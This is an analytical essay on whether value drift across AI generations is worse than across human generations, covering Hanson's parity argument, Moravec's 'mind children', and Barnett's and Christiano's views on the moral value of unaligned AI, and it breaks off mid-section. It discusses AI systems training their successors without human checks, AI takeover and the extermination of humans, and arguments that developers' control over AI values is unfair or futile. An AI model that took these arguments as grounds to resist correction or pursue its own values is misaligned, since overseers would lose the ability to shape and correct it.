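# Is value drift across AI generations worse than value drift across human generations?

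## What is being compared, and by what standard

Value drift is change, from one generation to the next, in what people or machines ultimately care about. Slavery supplies a familiar human case. Around 350 BCE Aristotle, in *Politics*, argued that some people are slaves by nature and that for them slavery is "both expedient and right". He knew that others disagreed: he mentions jurists who detested the idea that superior force could make one man the slave of another. The dissenters have since won so completely that the classicist Malcolm Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, took the trouble to say in a footnote that he does not accept the theory he was reconstructing. (As a northern European, he adds, he would be a natural slave himself.)

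So Aristotle's descendants hold values that he rejected, and few people call that a catastrophe. Some writers draw a lesson from this for artificial intelligence. Suppose that AI systems come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions, and that later systems care about different things from the ones people care about now. On this view that would be one more round of an old process. The parity argument puts the thought in steps:

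1. Human values have changed greatly over past generations, and mostly for reasons other than careful reflection.
2. They will go on changing, with or without AI, until our human descendants hold values that we would reject.
3. We accept this. We do not regard it as a catastrophe, and we do not think that we should control our descendants' values to prevent it.
4. AI successors would be descendants of ours too, and nothing about them makes a change in their values a different matter.
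5. So we have no special ground to reject value drift in AI successors.

The economist Robin Hanson is the argument's main defender. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he derives the second step from three assumptions: culture can mould people into very different shapes, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technology and the economy, and those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. The fourth step is the theme of his later Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he calls AI systems "literally our descendants".

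The conclusion is only about consistency. Someone who accepts every step except the third can reverse the argument and conclude that unguided drift is bad in both humans and AI systems.

### What counts as drift

More precisely, value drift is change in what agents ultimately care about that does not result from reflection the earlier agents would endorse. This definition excludes two kinds of change that people often count as value drift.

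A moral view can change because a belief about facts changes, while the underlying values stay the same. Heath points out that Aristotle cannot have thought non-Greeks incapable of reasoning, since he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and knew that Xerxes had organised an invasion of Greece. On Heath's reading, Aristotle thought natural slaves lacked something narrower, the ability to weigh many moral considerations together and so plan a good life as a whole. This psychological claim is false. If Aristotle had learned that and given up his defence of slavery, he would have corrected an error and kept his values. Heath writes in a footnote that he believes no human beings fit the description, and that enslaving such people would be unjust even if they existed. Only the second belief marks a possible difference between his values and Aristotle's.

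The definition also excludes change that the earlier agents would endorse on reflection, meaning that they would approve of it after learning the relevant facts and arguments and thinking them through. The traditional view, according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, is that Aristotle would have endorsed the abolition of slavery in this way. If he would have, abolition was not drift by this definition. The first step of the parity argument can therefore rely only on the historical change that remains after both exclusions.

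The word "ultimately" makes the definition hard to apply. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation between the AI researcher Katja Grace and Hanson. Grace used food to illustrate the distinction, saying she would not mind if her tastes changed but would mind if she no longer cared whether she had food she liked. Hanson replied that people have little idea which of their goals are fundamental, and cannot say whether they want profit in order to be liked or the reverse. He listed increasingly abstract things a person might value, from a particular song to hip hop, to music, to anything difficult and skilful that people enjoy in the way they enjoy music, and he could find no principle for choosing a level.

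How much values seem to have drifted depends on how abstractly they are described. Two generations may share no songs and both love music, so their values have changed completely if described as a taste for particular songs, and not at all if described as a love of music. A fair comparison of humans with AI systems has to use the same level of abstraction for both. It is easy to make the mistake of describing human change as new ways of pursuing old ends and AI change as the loss of the ends themselves.

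### Where an AI system's values come from

Developers train a present-day language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, most of it written by people. It thereby learns to reproduce a very wide range of human attitudes, including ones its developers dislike. Developers then narrow that range by scoring the model's answers and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores (the "reward") may come from human raters, from automatic checks such as whether a program runs, or from another model that judges each answer against written principles, which some developers call a constitution. Training produces dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or to admit uncertainty, rather than installing values directly. How far these dispositions amount to caring about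 anything is a harder question. The comparison with human generations depends on which outcomes a system would steer towards if it had the power to do so.

An AI generation is a new AI system that gets its values from a fresh round of training, whether people or earlier AI systems direct that training. Copies of one model belong to the same generation.

A handoff is a step at which one AI system shapes the values of its successor. It comes in degrees. A model that scores answers by principles which people wrote is already taking part in a weak one. A stronger handoff would have the older system write the training text, choose what to reward or redraft the principles, and at the far end no person would check the result. (The word has another use. The pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, means by it the transfer of high-stakes decisions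 from people to AI systems, which could happen without any AI system training another.)

Handoffs are the AI counterpart of upbringing, and Hanson expects them to work similarly. In the Quillette essay, he predicts that AI systems that help build better ones will tend to pass on the taste for art, law, friendship and liberty that people gave them. The question is becoming practical. In the newsletter *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026) reports that the leading AI companies use AI to speed up their own research and development, and do so more as the models improve. According to a 2026 statement that Clark reprints, these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Much of this work need not touch values. Code that makes training run faster is part of a handoff only where the older system's choices affect what the new system steers towards.

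### Three losses and three standards

People worry about three possible losses from AI successors: harm to people now alive, a future worth less than it might have been, and the end of the human line. Carlsmith reconstructs the first two as worries that AI systems are more likely than future humans to murder people, overthrow governments and seize property, and that they are more likely to have values whose pursuit leaves the future close to worthless. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post raises the third, writing that the death of all humans seems to be an important difference that Hanson does not highlight.

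Harm to living people, human extinction and the loss of a valuable future can each happen without the others. An AI system that faithfully serves a tyrant could do terrible harm to living people without any drift in its values. Humanity could die out without violence, over centuries of falling birth rates, and leave behind a civilisation of AI systems whose lives go very well. Or humans could survive in comfort on one planet while the rest of the reachable universe was used for purposes that nobody today would value.

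The parity argument fits the second case badly, since human descendants continue the human line whatever they value. It works best on the worth of the future, where two sets of changed values can be compared directly. It applies only partly to harm to the living. Hanson extends it to that case, remarking that anyone who expects human descendants to be far less likely than AI systems to kill older generations should ask how sure they are of that. But murder wrongs its victims whatever values the murderer's heirs hold, so accepting past value change gives no reason to accept murder.

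Whether a future is worth less also depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is present values, a future is good to the extent that it contains what people now want. If the standard is values on reflection, a future is good to the extent that people now alive would endorse it if they knew the facts and had thought through the arguments. An impartial standard gives no extra weight to humans or to present human preferences. For example, it might count the welfare of every being that can feel, whatever it is made of.

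The abolition of slavery shows how the verdicts can differ. It was a loss by the values Aristotle held when he wrote, but it may have been a gain by the values he would have reached on reflection. By a standard that gives a slave's welfare the same weight as a master's, it was a gain regardless of Aristotle's opinion. People arguing about AI often assume one of these standards without defending it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Michael T. Dale and Saad object that technical proposals tend to presuppose human preferences as the target for AI systems. They note that some humans are sadists, and that it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target.

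We can't judge whether a change in values was a loss by asking the successors whether they are glad of it. Carlsmith argues that almost anyone created with some set of values is glad that the process did not produce someone with different ones. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad. So the fact that people today are glad the Greeks did not fix the future's values to match their own does not show that the Greeks would have been wrong to try.

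### Drift per generation, per year and in total

"AI values will drift more" can mean at least three things, and a made-up example shows how much they differ. Suppose we could measure the distance between two sets of values in units. A human generation lasts 30 years, and its values differ from its parents' by 6 units. A new AI generation arrives every year, and its values differ from its predecessor's by 1 unit.

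| Measure | Human line | AI line |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per generation | 6 | 1 |
| Drift per year | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total after 300 years, every step in the same direction | 60 | 300 |
| Total after 300 years, steps in random directions | about 19 | about 17 |

Each AI system here drifts one-sixth as far from its maker's values as a human child does from its parents', but the AI line drifts five times as much per year. The total drift also depends on how the steps add up. If they all point the same way, *n* steps of size *d* carry values a distance of *n* × *d*. If each step's direction is random and independent of the last, the steps partly cancel, and the typical distance is only *d* × √*n*. In that case, with these numbers, the AI line ends up slightly closer to its starting point than the human line does over the same period.

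The totals change again if there is an anchor, meaning anything that pulls each new generation's values back towards a common starting point, as inherited human psychology may do. Suppose each human generation keeps only half of the departure that has built up before it, then adds its own 6 units in the same direction. The human total levels off at 12 units. An AI line with no anchor would reach 300 units after three centuries and still be growing.

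Which measure of drift matters depends on the loss in question. A developer would check drift per generation before releasing a successor, because it measures how close the new system's values are to those of the system that made it. Total drift matters for the value of the long-run future, and a lineage that drifts slowly but never stops can do worse than one that drifts fast and soon settles. Drift per year matters to people now alive, because it determines how strange the successors they meet will be. Hanson concedes that if a decade held a thousand years' worth of cultural change at current rates, nobody could be confident that the older minds would get to retire in peace. But in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he writes that he does not see why clock time should matter, compared with the rate of events that the creatures involved experience.

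### A new kind of loss, or a greater one

People who consider AI and human value drift comparably bad make two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that AI drift brings no new kind of loss. Bentham's Bulldog argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so the strangeness of future AI values "is not a unique downside". The stronger claim is that AI drift brings no greater loss, or not much greater. According to notes of an interview by AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson thinks AI is not much worse than other future scenarios in how much future value it is likely to destroy.

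The weaker claim is false if AI drift could cause even one loss that human drift could not. The obvious candidate is the end of the human line, which Hanson can dispute only by counting AI systems as part of that line. Another is a future in which nobody feels anything. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace objects to a world where some process with no experience makes a number go up. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration* that we know so little about which physical systems are conscious that every change people make to their bodies and surroundings has carried some risk of ending consciousness. He adds that AI may bring more such changes, faster. If he is right, the danger predates AI, but by his own account AI may increase it.

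Most replies to the parity argument are aimed at its stronger claim rather than its weaker one. The reasons given are the greater speed of AI drift, its irreversibility, the number of AI generations and the lack of a shared human nature to limit the drift. These are reasons to expect more of a kind of loss that humans already know. A person can accept one claim and doubt the other. bgarfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that no generation has ever really chosen its future, since nobody decided that farming would replace foraging or that complex states would arise, and that AI therefore could not take away control that humanity never had. But bgarfinkel also thinks the outcome could be much worse by current values than the coming of agriculture was by the values of hunter-gatherers, and notes that human biology at least biases people strongly towards certain values, while AI systems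 need not share that bias.

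## The case that changing AI values are ordinary descendant change

The parity argument depends most on its fourth step, that AI successors are our descendants. If AI systems are only machines that people build, people's tolerance of their grandchildren's opinions has no bearing on AI values. Hanson has argued for this step for more than a decade and insists that he means "descendant" literally.

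### From Moravec to Hanson

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed that humans rely not only on their genes but also on a fast-growing body of information kept in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and that machines do more of the work of maintaining it each year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he argued, culture will be able to evolve without human bodies, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. In the subtitle of *Human Culture*, a chapter in a volume on artificial life, Moravec (1989) described the takeover as already under way.

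In a 1995 *Wired* interview, partly archived by Elon University, Moravec described machines as humanity's children. He said evolution fitted people for villages of at most 200 relatives and friends, but they now live among millions of strangers and do work that does not come naturally. People could change themselves, he said, or build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions". In Quillette, Hanson credits the term "mind children" to Moravec and to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

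Moravec predicted a succession, and Hanson uses much the same picture to answer people who fear one. An early example is his 2012 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's paper on the "intelligence explosion". A LessWrong user later reposted the reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote as if AI had created an unprecedented situation, and Hanson answered that their concerns had little to do with how artificial our descendants will be.

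In a 2018 post on value drift, he generalized the point. He conceded that an artificial mind could in principle have any values, but he expected early AI systems to take over jobs that humans do now, or similar ones. He also saw no obvious limit on how far human values could change. Most human value drift happens because new people replace old ones, and he could not see why new people with new values were less of a problem than new AI systems with new values.

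The arrival of ChatGPT brought the argument a larger audience. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson argued that opponents were "othering" AI systems, meaning that they treated them as a group to suspect and dominate because they seemed dangerously different. Most people disapprove of doing this to other humans, and many disapprove of doing it to animals. He attributed it partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which grows with people's uncertainty about the future.

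### From heredity to indulgence

The argument starts with a broad definition of "gene", which Hanson uses in the mind-children essay to mean whatever parts of a person code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA. He says that most of them have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years, so that what a child learns from other people now shapes human behaviour more than changes in DNA do.

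AI companies are giving their systems this cultural inheritance. They want products that can work alongside people, so they train them to express and value what people value. In the 2023 conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson said that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because we made it care. Grace doubted this, replying that it could briefly pretend to care. Hanson answered that, whatever is true of ChatGPT, its descendants will have real values and experiences and will sincerely continue our quarrels.

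Hanson calls such systems descendants based on a definition he gives in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Some things tend to cause later things that resemble them and share this tendency. Where selection can act on the tendency, it spreads, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. A thing can do this by lasting, since its future self resembles it, by making existing things more like itself, as when one person persuades another, or by creating new things. Reproduction through DNA is a special case.

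Hanson accepts the odd results. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, he counts those pebbles as the kicker's descendants. He also counts an avalanche that someone sets off, a computer virus, and a novel that leads other writers to produce similar novels. He considers most of these poor descendants, because they share few features with the person who started them and the line soon dies out, as a mule's does.

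Hanson argues that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even different ones. Human-level AI systems lie in our future, so they do not compete with us yet. Treating them as invading aliens therefore means treating descendants as rivals, which he calls "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson illustrates his argument with a proposal to ban emigration from Earth. The proposer argues that space is much bigger than Earth, so space people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone at home, and that the safe course is to let nobody leave. Hanson thinks this is a mistake because no space people exist yet. Every family line is still on Earth, so a ban wouldn't protect one line from another and would only stop all of them from spreading. Human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible minds,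 and in his analogy AI systems are the emigrants who will settle the rest.

In the conversations Lantz reports, Hanson turns this into a theory of which loyalties make evolutionary sense. He calls a faction fertile if people who promote it also promote their own genes or memes (pieces of culture that people copy from one another). Family and home region are fertile factions. One's own generation is not, because favouring it over later generations leaves nothing behind. Hanson also counts it as infertile to side with Earth against space, or with biological minds against artificial ones. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that a creature loyal to its lineage will outcompete one loyal to its present features.

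The last step is historical, and Hanson states it most fully in his February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that descendants have always grown more capable relative to their living ancestors, until they could win most conflicts with them. Descendants have also changed norms and priorities against their ancestors' wishes, yet the ancestors have mostly kept making sacrifices for them. These trends held even as longer lives and faster cultural change widened the range of conflicting values present at the same time. Hanson's default forecast is that AI systems will also change their priorities and win their conflicts with us. Stopping them would take powers over descendants that no earlier generation has had. He adds that if most AI issues are really issues about the future, there is less point in thinking about AI in particular.

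### The charge of proving too much

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson reduced the case to two claims. First, we can infer little from how a mind was trained about what it will want in new circumstances, and most things a powerful AI might want would lead it to kill us. Second, minds that feel joy or embody anything else of value are rare, so training is unlikely to produce them.

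Hanson objects that this reasoning isn't specific to AI, because natural selection and culture also shape minds in ways that are hard to foresee. He divides any future creatures that have changed through training or selection into a small "us" and a big "them". We cannot predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than we are. By the same logic, they will kill us, so we must prevent any large, changed group of descendants from ever existing. By the second claim, neither group will be happy, so he asks why anybody should mind.

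An argument proves too much if its premises also support a conclusion that its supporters reject, so Hanson's charge succeeds only if the premises apply to human descendants too. One reader replied that selection starting from humans will probably produce modified humans, not something alien. This reply has force over short periods. If minds worth having occupy a small region among all possible minds, a process that starts inside the region and takes small steps will stay there for some time, while a process that starts elsewhere has to find it. Hanson would say that AI systems also start inside the region because they learn from human culture. Whether they do is a factual question that his logical charge doesn't settle. The charge is stronger over very many generations, since small steps can carry human descendants out of the region as well. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook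 this because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

Another commenter under Hanson's post defended the book by accepting the general conclusion. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine, the commenter wrote, but that does not mean every change to a car's design will wreck it. Knowledgeable, well-meant changes may leave the engine running, while random changes to the blueprint will certainly break it. The commenter argued that fun and other valuable things likewise survive only if beings who love them deliberately make more beings who do. Hanson replied that the book does not discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they are easier to make in human descendants than in AI ones.

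His question is a good one, but it does not obviously favour either side. An engineer can retrain a model thousands of times and test the result, which no parent can do with a child. But parents start with a child who already has most of what they want to pass on. The engine reply escapes the charge of proving too much, but anyone who makes it has to regard unguided drift in humans as ruinous too, and so reject the parity argument's third step.

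Hanson also doubts three of the book's premises, and these doubts would matter even if the charge failed. The first premise is that joy and happiness are rare among possible minds. He thinks they are probably common, but he gives no reason, and five months later he wrote that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. If so, he can reasonably doubt the premise, but he has no basis for asserting the opposite.

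Hanson also doubts that past training tells us nothing about what a mind will want. Some readers thought this unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they read as saying only that nobody can predict the details. Hanson answered that if people could predict the broad features of an AI system's values, they could build systems whose broad features they liked. In response to a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream or sucralose was predictable. Any creature with limited powers will have rough detectors for things that usually help it, such as sugar, and new things that resemble them will set off those detectors. Erich Grunewald replied by asking about poetry, chess, monasticism and the peacock's tail. He wrote that Lieder's account may show that training will misfire somewhere, without showing how. If Grunewald is right, knowing that an AI's values will broadly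 resemble ours is less reassuring than Hanson thinks, because a process that broadly favours having children also produced monasticism.

Hanson's last doubt is about whether people can influence an AI system only early on, as he says Yudkowsky and Soares assume. He thinks there might be a long period in which people watch how systems behave and reward what they like. The philosopher Maarten Boudry supports him with a comparison to dogs, in a passage that Vasco Grilo quoted in the comments on his repost of the essay. Breeders control which dogs reproduce, so most dogs are friendly, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4, in Boudry's example, does not produce GPT-5 on its own. It is unclear how long people will keep this control, since Clark reports that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

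Dividing humans and AI systems into "us" and "them" is also questionable. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that Hanson also denies that AI systems would form a united front. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and little sense of themselves as a group. If AI systems are similarly divided, their combined strength is a poor measure of the danger from any one faction. Another commenter replies that this helps only if many of the systems have values close to ours, since otherwise the result for humans could be much the same.

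### Whether descent gives a reason to care

Readers of Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* mostly objected to its use of the word "descendants." One said that few evolutionary biologists would accept it, because in biology the word means offspring and their offspring. This does little to weaken Hanson's argument, since he can stipulate a wider meaning. The same reader objected, more seriously, that people care about their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that calling machines descendants does not extend that care to them. Another reader doubted that anyone values descendants merely for being descendants, arguing that people are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity because its members share a certain kind of experience.

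A commenter on the repost of Hanson's 2012 reply, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, had made a similar point with harsher examples. We can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our child, but nobody thinks we should treat it like one. Hanson needs a separate argument that AI systems resemble descendants in the respects that matter. His own pebble example also shows this, because if a kicked pebble is a descendant and we owe it nothing, descent alone gives us no reason to care about something.

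Hanson also argues that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, least hurt our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably score well on these criteria.

The criteria are more useful than the definition, and they favour AI systems less than Hanson suggests. He may be right that AI systems inherit features from us, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AI systems to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that the systems will have values like ours. Present systems need our support, though they will need it less as they become more capable. The criterion about harm to other descendants covers what people who fear AI worry about, since those descendants include our grandchildren.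 We can't count it in favour of AI systems without first settling whether they will be dangerous. The ability to spread widely counts in a descendant's favour only if we already have reason to want it to spread.

Tim Tyler, who writes a blog about cultural evolution, instead disputes the first step, that AIs are our descendants. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he argues that Hanson confuses genes with memes. Humans carry several lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, so anyone who calls something our descendant needs to say on which line. AI systems may inherit our memes, but they will not inherit our DNA unless people go to considerable trouble to preserve it in them. Tyler sees protests against replacement as a response to competition between lineages, not as an evolutionary mistake. He adds that Hanson's scheme would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as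 our descendants.

The bacteria example is a weak objection because Hanson already admits pebbles, but the point about lineages is stronger. Tyler thinks memes and DNA have long competed for human resources, and he explains falling birth rates by saying that people put effort into learning and passing on ideas instead of raising babies. If he is right, our culture can succeed at our genes' expense, and an instruction to favour one's descendants has two conflicting interpretations. Hanson responds that using DNA to encode our features "was a temporary choice". That may be a fair description of the long run, but it does not explain why someone who cares about their biological family should favour memes over genes.

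The space analogy has the same weakness, and Hanson partly concedes it. He allows in Quillette that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. If parents count descendants by DNA, nearly all of them are in that position with AI, because a child could move to Mars but could not become a language model. The analogy therefore works only for people who already count descendants by culture. Mowshowitz had a different worry, that the settlers might come back stronger, having given up music, art and everything else that people at home care about.

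Even if Hanson is right about what natural selection favours, it does not follow that we should want it. People who use contraception are not usually mistaken about their own interests, though they are failing badly by the standard of reproductive success. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that only moral reasoning, not evolution, could settle which loyalties we ought to have. Hanson answered, in Lantz's paraphrase, that what evolution favours could be a moral reason. He seems to think that we are often unsure what we want, and that when we find a loyalty in ourselves, a theory that predicts it gives us some reason to endorse it. This might work for love of one's children, but it works poorly for loyalty to AI systems, because most people do not find that loyalty in themselves and Hanson has to tell them that their instincts are misfiring.

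The Darwinian view does not reliably support indulgence towards AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems evolve by natural selection, and that this should alarm us because selection tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. Boudry disputes this in *The Selfish Machine*. He argues that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, but that cases differ in, for example, how faithfully copies reproduce the original, and some are much further than others from the standard biological case. In AI development, people with foresight choose what survives, and they may well choose docility. Yet the scholarly version of *The Selfish Machine* agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. So whether AI systems deserve indulgence or caution depends on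 who controls their reproduction, which the word "descendant" does not specify.

Hanson also argues from history that ancestors would need unprecedented powers to stop their descendants from changing their values. That is true of human children, but developers already have many of those powers over AI systems, since they choose the training data, the rewards and which models to release. Hanson can reply that developers will not keep these powers indefinitely, and that enforcing such control across the world would need a kind of global government with dangers of its own. This practical objection to permanent control has much less force against taking care over the next few generations of systems. The historical record also does not show that conflicts with AI would be as mild as those between human generations. Another commenter on the 2012 reply noted that human descendants have seldom had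 both the ability and the desire to exterminate their living ancestors.

Hanson sometimes also appeals to fairness. He told Grace that we let our children choose some of what they become, so we could let AI systems choose too. But before training, no system exists to make that choice. If developers can build either a system that is friendly to humans or one that is not, they settle its values whichever they pick, and picking the friendly one wrongs no unfriendly system that might have existed. Carlsmith makes the same point with a boulder rolling towards a button that will create one person. Someone who diverts it to a button that will create a different person has not brainwashed the first. Fairness does seem to matter once a system exists and can object to what people do to it, whether or not we call it a descendant.

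Some readers of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post about the conversation, took his argument to be that values which cannot last are not worth defending. One replied that they had no reason to give up their current values just because human values change. Another thought this missed what was right in Hanson's case, which is that drift is a general problem, like ageing, and would remain even if there were no AI or if AI systems behaved as well as people. This reader still wanted to postpone any large drift until people could judge which directions were desirable, and thought that was worth more than ten years out of the next billion.

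Hanson himself does not think descent from us is enough to make an AI civilisation good, since some possible descendants would disappoint him. When Mowshowitz asked how badly AI systems would have to turn out before he wished that nobody had built them, Hanson found it hard to judge. But he said he would be disappointed by a vast uniformity with no complexity, because the universe already looks like that to him and he hopes for something better.

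## The case that unfamiliar AI values may be no worse by an impartial standard

Hanson's argument works only if AI systems are our descendants in a sense that gives us a reason to care about them. Total utilitarians can reach a similar conclusion without that premise. They rank futures by total well-being, regardless of who has it. Some measure well-being by good experiences and others by satisfied preferences. If the members of an AI civilisation want things that no human would want, and get them, their satisfaction counts as much as ours would have, so the difference between their preferences and ours is not in itself a loss.

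In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett applied this reasoning to technical alignment, the work of making AI systems share human preferences. He concluded that a total utilitarian should regard the value of this work as very uncertain, and plausibly close to neutral. In the discussion below the essay, he put the chance that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards above 30 per cent, and perhaps above 40.

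### Three moral views of unaligned AI

Many total utilitarians are also longtermists, who think that the far future matters most because it could contain so many lives. They usually treat human extinction as the worst disaster. Barnett objects that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid, which would leave the universe empty, than to AI systems, which would probably build their own civilisation if they replaced humans. The utilitarian therefore has to compare two populated futures, and might prefer the AI one if AI systems turned resources into well-being more efficiently.

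Barnett uses the term "species preservationists" for people who want humanity to continue for its own sake, apart from the interests of any particular people. They would clearly value alignment, and they would also value delaying AI if AI posed any real risk to the species. They would accept a century's delay in curing ageing, and the billions of early deaths that would result, if the delay lowered the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects this view, which he thinks discriminates by species.

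Near-termists care mainly about people who are alive now or will be within about the next hundred years. They have a strong reason to want alignment, because AI systems that share people's preferences will want to keep them alive. But delaying AI would also deprive these people of whatever wealth and extra years of life it would have brought them. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking for the gains AI might bring. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives would justify more risk, because years gained and years lost are in the same units. Barnett guesses that near-termists should oppose delay if the chance of extinction or something similarly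 bad is below one in three.

Barnett is drawn to total utilitarianism and near-termism, and he supports alignment work for the sake of people alive today. His impartial argument concerns only the value of the long-run future. It does not show that people alive today would be safe from harm, and it does not count human extinction as a loss.

### Children, corporations and paperclips

*When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives two reasons it could be good for AI systems to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. Their goals might be the same as ours, or they might flourish on their own terms and we might be happy for them. Christiano called the second possibility a plausible plan B. He tentatively guessed that it would recover a quarter of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, though he thought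 further reflection could move the figure down to zero or above 90 per cent.

Christiano argued that an AI system might be a moral patient, meaning that its welfare matters for its own sake, and still be a bad choice to run the universe. Sympathy for AI systems tends to blur this distinction. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Christiano traced this feeling to a comparison with the children we raise, and argued that the corporations we create are just as good a comparison. He thought it was as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading out and pursuing its own strange kind of profit as to imagine AI systems spreading out and making their own strange kind of art.

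The corporation analogy is also a problem for Hanson, because it suggests that something can inherit a culture without inheriting what its members ultimately want. A corporation consists of people and works through their language and habits, yet it can pursue ends that few of its employees care about.

Barnett accepts that an AI system's goals may look arbitrary but denies that this makes them worthless. He sees a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch as no worthier in itself than an AI system's desire for a paperclip. A utilitarian cares about the satisfaction someone gets from having the object. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers who enjoyed their work could therefore contain a great deal of value. Christiano doubted that value would arise indirectly like this. He wrote in the comments on his own essay that an AI system's preferences matter far more than its experiences. Even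 if the things it wanted to make were conscious, he expected little worthwhile experience to result, because nobody would be trying to produce it.

Christiano described an unaligned successor that might deserve trust. People would run a simulation of Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. He called this implausible as a plan and used it to explore a version of the golden rule. If we would want a more powerful civilisation to be generous to us, we have some reason to be generous to creatures who would do the same in our place. Those creatures could want very different things from us, but they would have to be generous in our position, and nothing ensures that an arbitrary AI system would be. Christiano preferred to build aligned AI even if an unaligned successor would probably be good, because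 people who keep control can still hand it over later.

### Why Barnett expects AI minds to be conscious and partly familiar

Barnett's evidence on consciousness comes partly from biology. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and their brains have almost no corresponding structures. If both are conscious, consciousness has probably evolved more than once and is not a rare accident. His evidence that octopuses are conscious is mostly that many people, including his Twitter followers, believe it. He adds that in most theories from philosophy and cognitive science, consciousness is a kind of information processing and biology matters little. In global workspace theory, for example, a mental state becomes conscious, roughly, when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised parts at once. A sufficiently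 sophisticated AI system could meet that description whatever its goals.

Barnett's evidence on values comes from training. Aligned and unaligned systems would be pretrained on much the same human text, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Barnett allows that a system could learn these ideas without adopting any of them. But he expects them to influence its preferences, so that an unaligned system would want things similar to what humans want, not something as perverse as paperclips. There is separate empirical evidence on how much present models take from human data.

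Even if aligned and unaligned AI systems are both conscious, there may be a utilitarian reason to prefer the aligned ones, because some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings and AI systems that shared human preferences might pursue that aim. Barnett considers this argument better than the one from consciousness but still weak. Few humans are total utilitarians, and birth rates are falling. When people bring conscious creatures into existence, it is mostly for some other purpose, such as food. People also tend to want wild habitats left alone, so they would not cover protected land with data centres even if these could house immense numbers of conscious minds. Barnett expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AI systems serving them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or non-conscious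 systems did the work more cheaply, and he sees no reason for this to change if the customers were AI systems.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that Barnett was wrong about where most value would come from. Greenblatt expects almost all future value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, because deliberate effort can produce far more worthwhile experience from a given amount of computing power than economic activity produces by accident. These agents need not be numerous. In his example, people who care about doing good on a vast scale hold 10 per cent of resources, and people competing for status hold the other 90 per cent. If the status-seekers mostly want land on Earth or the best-looking stars, the altruists can buy most of the computing power cheaply.

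Barnett answered that a being who makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as one who creates another happy being out of kindness. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about numbers. Around ten billion selfish humans can enjoy only a limited amount of well-being, while someone who wants more happy beings to exist can keep creating them. Greenblatt also suspected that current training methods would produce AI systems that want certain outcomes in the world but don't particularly want pleasant experiences of their own. If he is right about where value comes from, Barnett's observation that few humans are utilitarians matters much less. A utilitarian should ask whether any substantial group of future agents will try to create well-being, and whether such a group is more likely under human or AI control.

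### Shah's re-rolled values

Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, similarly found it "pretty wild" to think that unaligned AI systems would serve utilitarian ends better than humans would, since we know that some humans are total utilitarians and do not know what the AI systems would value.

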